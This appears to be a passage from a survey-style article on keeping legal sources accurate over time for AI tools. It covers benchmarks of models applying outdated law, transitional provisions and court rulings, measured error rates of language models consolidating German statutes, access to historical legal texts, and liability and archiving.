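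The tests show two opposite errors. A model trained before the amendment may apply the old rule to a new case, as in the tenancy answer. A model trained after it may apply the new rule to an old case, such as by giving 60 days for a notice of June 2025. The second error is common. In a test cited by Bae, which used 51,956 Chinese civil judgments, nine models strongly favoured the newer law.

Other benchmarks are designed to identify specific gaps in a model's knowledge. *LexKairos* (2026) tests whether a model can give the date on which a version of a statute took effect, and identify the version in force at a given time. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tests whether a model can identify which of two Chinese statutes a given provision comes from and, separately, whether it can determine when each version applies. A model could recognise both versions of section 12 and still get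 the date of the change wrong.

*Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (2026) scores figures against a history of each value. Such a history can also be used to tell outdated answers from invented ones. For section 12, "30 days" would be outdated because it matches an earlier entry, while "45 days" would be invented because it matches none.

In *NitiBench+*, models scored lower on questions about repealed sections when they had the current law, because it contained no provision for them to cite.

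### Where a date filter is not enough

An amending law often contains transitional provisions, which keep the old rule in force for some people or for some time. Suppose the Act that amended section 12 had also kept the 30-day period for existing tenancies until the end of 2025. A filter for the version in force on 10 August 2025 would return the 60-day version, but the 30-day period would still apply to a tenant who had moved in the year before.

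Bae studied a real case of this. South Korea changed its definition of a small or medium enterprise (SME) from 2015, but a transitional provision let firms that qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Korean amending laws put such provisions in closing articles called addenda. The official consolidated text lists all past addenda at the end, including those no longer in effect, so readers have to work out which still apply.

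Bae wrote a program that applied the rules and compared its results with the status that listed firms had reported in 10,901 annual reports. Adding that one transitional provision raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. Most firms were unaffected, but a tool that ignored the provision would have misjudged many of the others, even though the text it quoted was in force.

Bae also measured how much of the necessary law a filter finds. The main statutory article, in the right version for the date, made up only 16% of the provisions a decision required, but this is a weak baseline because it supplies one provision where about six are needed. A list of three provisions in the right versions covered 48%. A program that followed references to lower-ranking rules and included the addenda found all the required provisions, though Bae had drawn up the list of those provisions while building the program.

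A simple rule such as "use the latest document issued before the date" can select the wrong document. Revenue Procedures appear in the autumn and govern the following year. When a tax return for 2018 was filed in April 2019, the latest document was therefore the one for 2019. The rule chose the wrong document in all 11 tax years that Bae checked. Choosing by the period stated in each document gave the right one every time.

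A provision can still be ambiguous once it has been found. The Korean addendum left it unclear whether a firm could claim a further three-year grace period after March 2018. Of the 189 annual reports for which the two readings gave different results, 130 fitted the reading that Bae favoured. When four language models wrote programs from different selections of the law, no method of selection was better for all four.

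### Tracking what courts have done

A graph could handle transitional provisions and court rulings better than a filter, because it can record which event changed which rule and for whom. De Martim treats a binding ruling as an event like an amendment, except that it changes a provision's meaning but not its text. If a user asks about imprisonment in Brazil in 2017, a system could return the constitutional text together with the 2016 ruling.

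Nobody seems to have measured this advantage. De Martim's 2025 paper leaves both experiments and court decisions to future work, and the 2026 paper has no benchmark either. The 2026 paper lists questions that a designer would first have to answer, such as which decisions bind other courts, whether a ruling applies to events before it or only to the parties, and what the graph should contain when two courts disagree. If one court accepts a text message as written notice and another doesn't, a graph with one current meaning for each provision has to misrepresent one of the rulings.

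Citators already do part of this work for cases, but their entries need dates as much as statutes do. A citator that marked Brazil's 2009 decision as overruled in 2016 would have been right for three years but misleading after 2019, when the court restored the 2009 rule. A later decision can also contradict an earlier one without mentioning it, so an editor has to judge whether the earlier case is still good law.

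Language models are an unreliable substitute for those editors. Prior and colleagues cite a study in which models became less accurate on overruled cases as the time between the original decision and the one overruling it grew.

### Applying amendments automatically

Silber (2023), in *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law*, set out to keep consolidated text current automatically by turning each amending instruction into a small program that edits the old text. The result must be free of errors and available quickly, and the program must apply changes exactly as written, without interpreting them. This is difficult when an instruction is ambiguous. If section 12 mentions 30 days twice, once for the notice and once for returning the deposit, the instruction "for '30' substitute '60'" doesn't specify which number to change.

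Later projects gave the task to language models. *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation* (2025) trains a generative model specifically for it. Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*, measured the errors. They tested models on 908 pairs of a German law and an amendment, drawn from four major codes:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
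| Similarity to the correct text | 93% to 99% |
| Exact match after one amendment | 50.3% |
| Exact match after a chain of amendments | 20.5% |

The high similarity is weak evidence that the text is correct, because one wrong number barely lowers it. Exact match is too strict, because it counts a stray space as a failure. But legal experts who examined the output found errors that mattered, and Prior and colleagues conclude that people must check every such text before anyone relies on it.

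Errors also accumulate, because each new version starts from the last. If every step independently had a 50.3% chance of being exact, only 25% of texts would be exact after two amendments and 13% after three. A publisher can limit this by correcting each version before applying the next amendment. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but the error rate must be very low for heavily amended texts, such as one French tax article that has had 94 versions.

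Some fields have no consolidated text to start from. Shah and colleagues collected 111 Indian legal instruments on rooftop solar power and used an AI pipeline to extract 186 links showing which clause had changed which. Two of the researchers checked a random 34 links and judged that 5 involved no change. The pipeline also found links for only 11 of the 14 replaced clauses in the final test. Unlike a missing link, a false one can make a valid clause look obsolete.

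Editors can leave the easiest checks to software. A program can confirm that the versions of a section neither overlap nor leave an unexplained gap, that each new version comes from an amending law, and that the figures in the amendment appear in the new text. If the amendment contains "60" and the new section 12 doesn't, the program can hold the text back. Editors can then concentrate on transitional provisions, tacit repeals and ambiguous instructions.

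Legislatures could make the task easier by drafting more clearly. Colombo's platform for Italian law analyses bills before publication so that drafters can remove ambiguity and needless complexity.

### Who pays, and who answers for mistakes

In some countries, the state publishes most of the information needed to keep the sources correct. South Korea's National Law Information Center publishes every past version of a law with its effective date, and France's official service supplies the full history of each article.

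Germany has been less open. *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021) relied on a commercial provider, juris, for past versions of federal law, and its authors were not allowed to share the text. The official website, which the justice ministry runs with juris, had only current versions. In 2026, Prior and colleagues still found no public, authoritative, machine-readable database of past versions. Although German ministries were funding their research, they used buzer.de, a private website with unofficial texts.

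A graph such as de Martim's costs more than dated texts because lawyers have to map each law to the ontology and keep adding amendments and rulings. The 2025 proposal reduces this cost by reusing the official structure and subject classification. De Martim argues that a cheaper system saves money only by leaving its users to suffer from its errors. That argument is fair for court filings or benefit decisions, but for a database of tax rates, dated articles and a filter may be enough.

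Responsibility for mistakes often falls on the reader. Brazilian compilations that include all amendments are unofficial, as are the texts on buzer.de, so a mistake in them does not change the law. A lawyer answers to the court for what a filing contains, as in *Mata v. Avianca*. A tenant who leaves after 30 days because of an outdated answer loses a month in the home. To recover anything from the database's publisher, either would first have to show what the database contained on the day they used it, and the outcome would then depend on the contract and local law.

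### Keeping old copies

An archive of dated snapshots provides that evidence. It also lets researchers repeat an experiment. They can no longer do this with the sparse Ukrainian citation graph because a routine update overwrote it.

Bae's work shows how much can depend on the exact edition of a source. Bae used TAXSIM, an established calculator of US income tax, as an answer key. For a single person aged 66 with $593,000 of income in 2023, the official amounts give a tax of $173,949.50. The March 2024 edition of TAXSIM returned $176,593.00, so a model that calculated this tax correctly would have failed the test. TAXSIM had applied the 2022 tax rates and a standard deduction that combined the basic amount for 2023 with the extra amount for age from 2022. Because Bae recorded the edition, other researchers can check whether a later one corrects the figure.

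A snapshot is useful even where the database stores both valid time and recording time, because an error in those records would otherwise be hard to detect. The archived snapshots should stay out of the search index, though. Most sections don't change between snapshots, so a search across all the snapshots could return five identical copies of section 12 and leave no room in the results for section 15.
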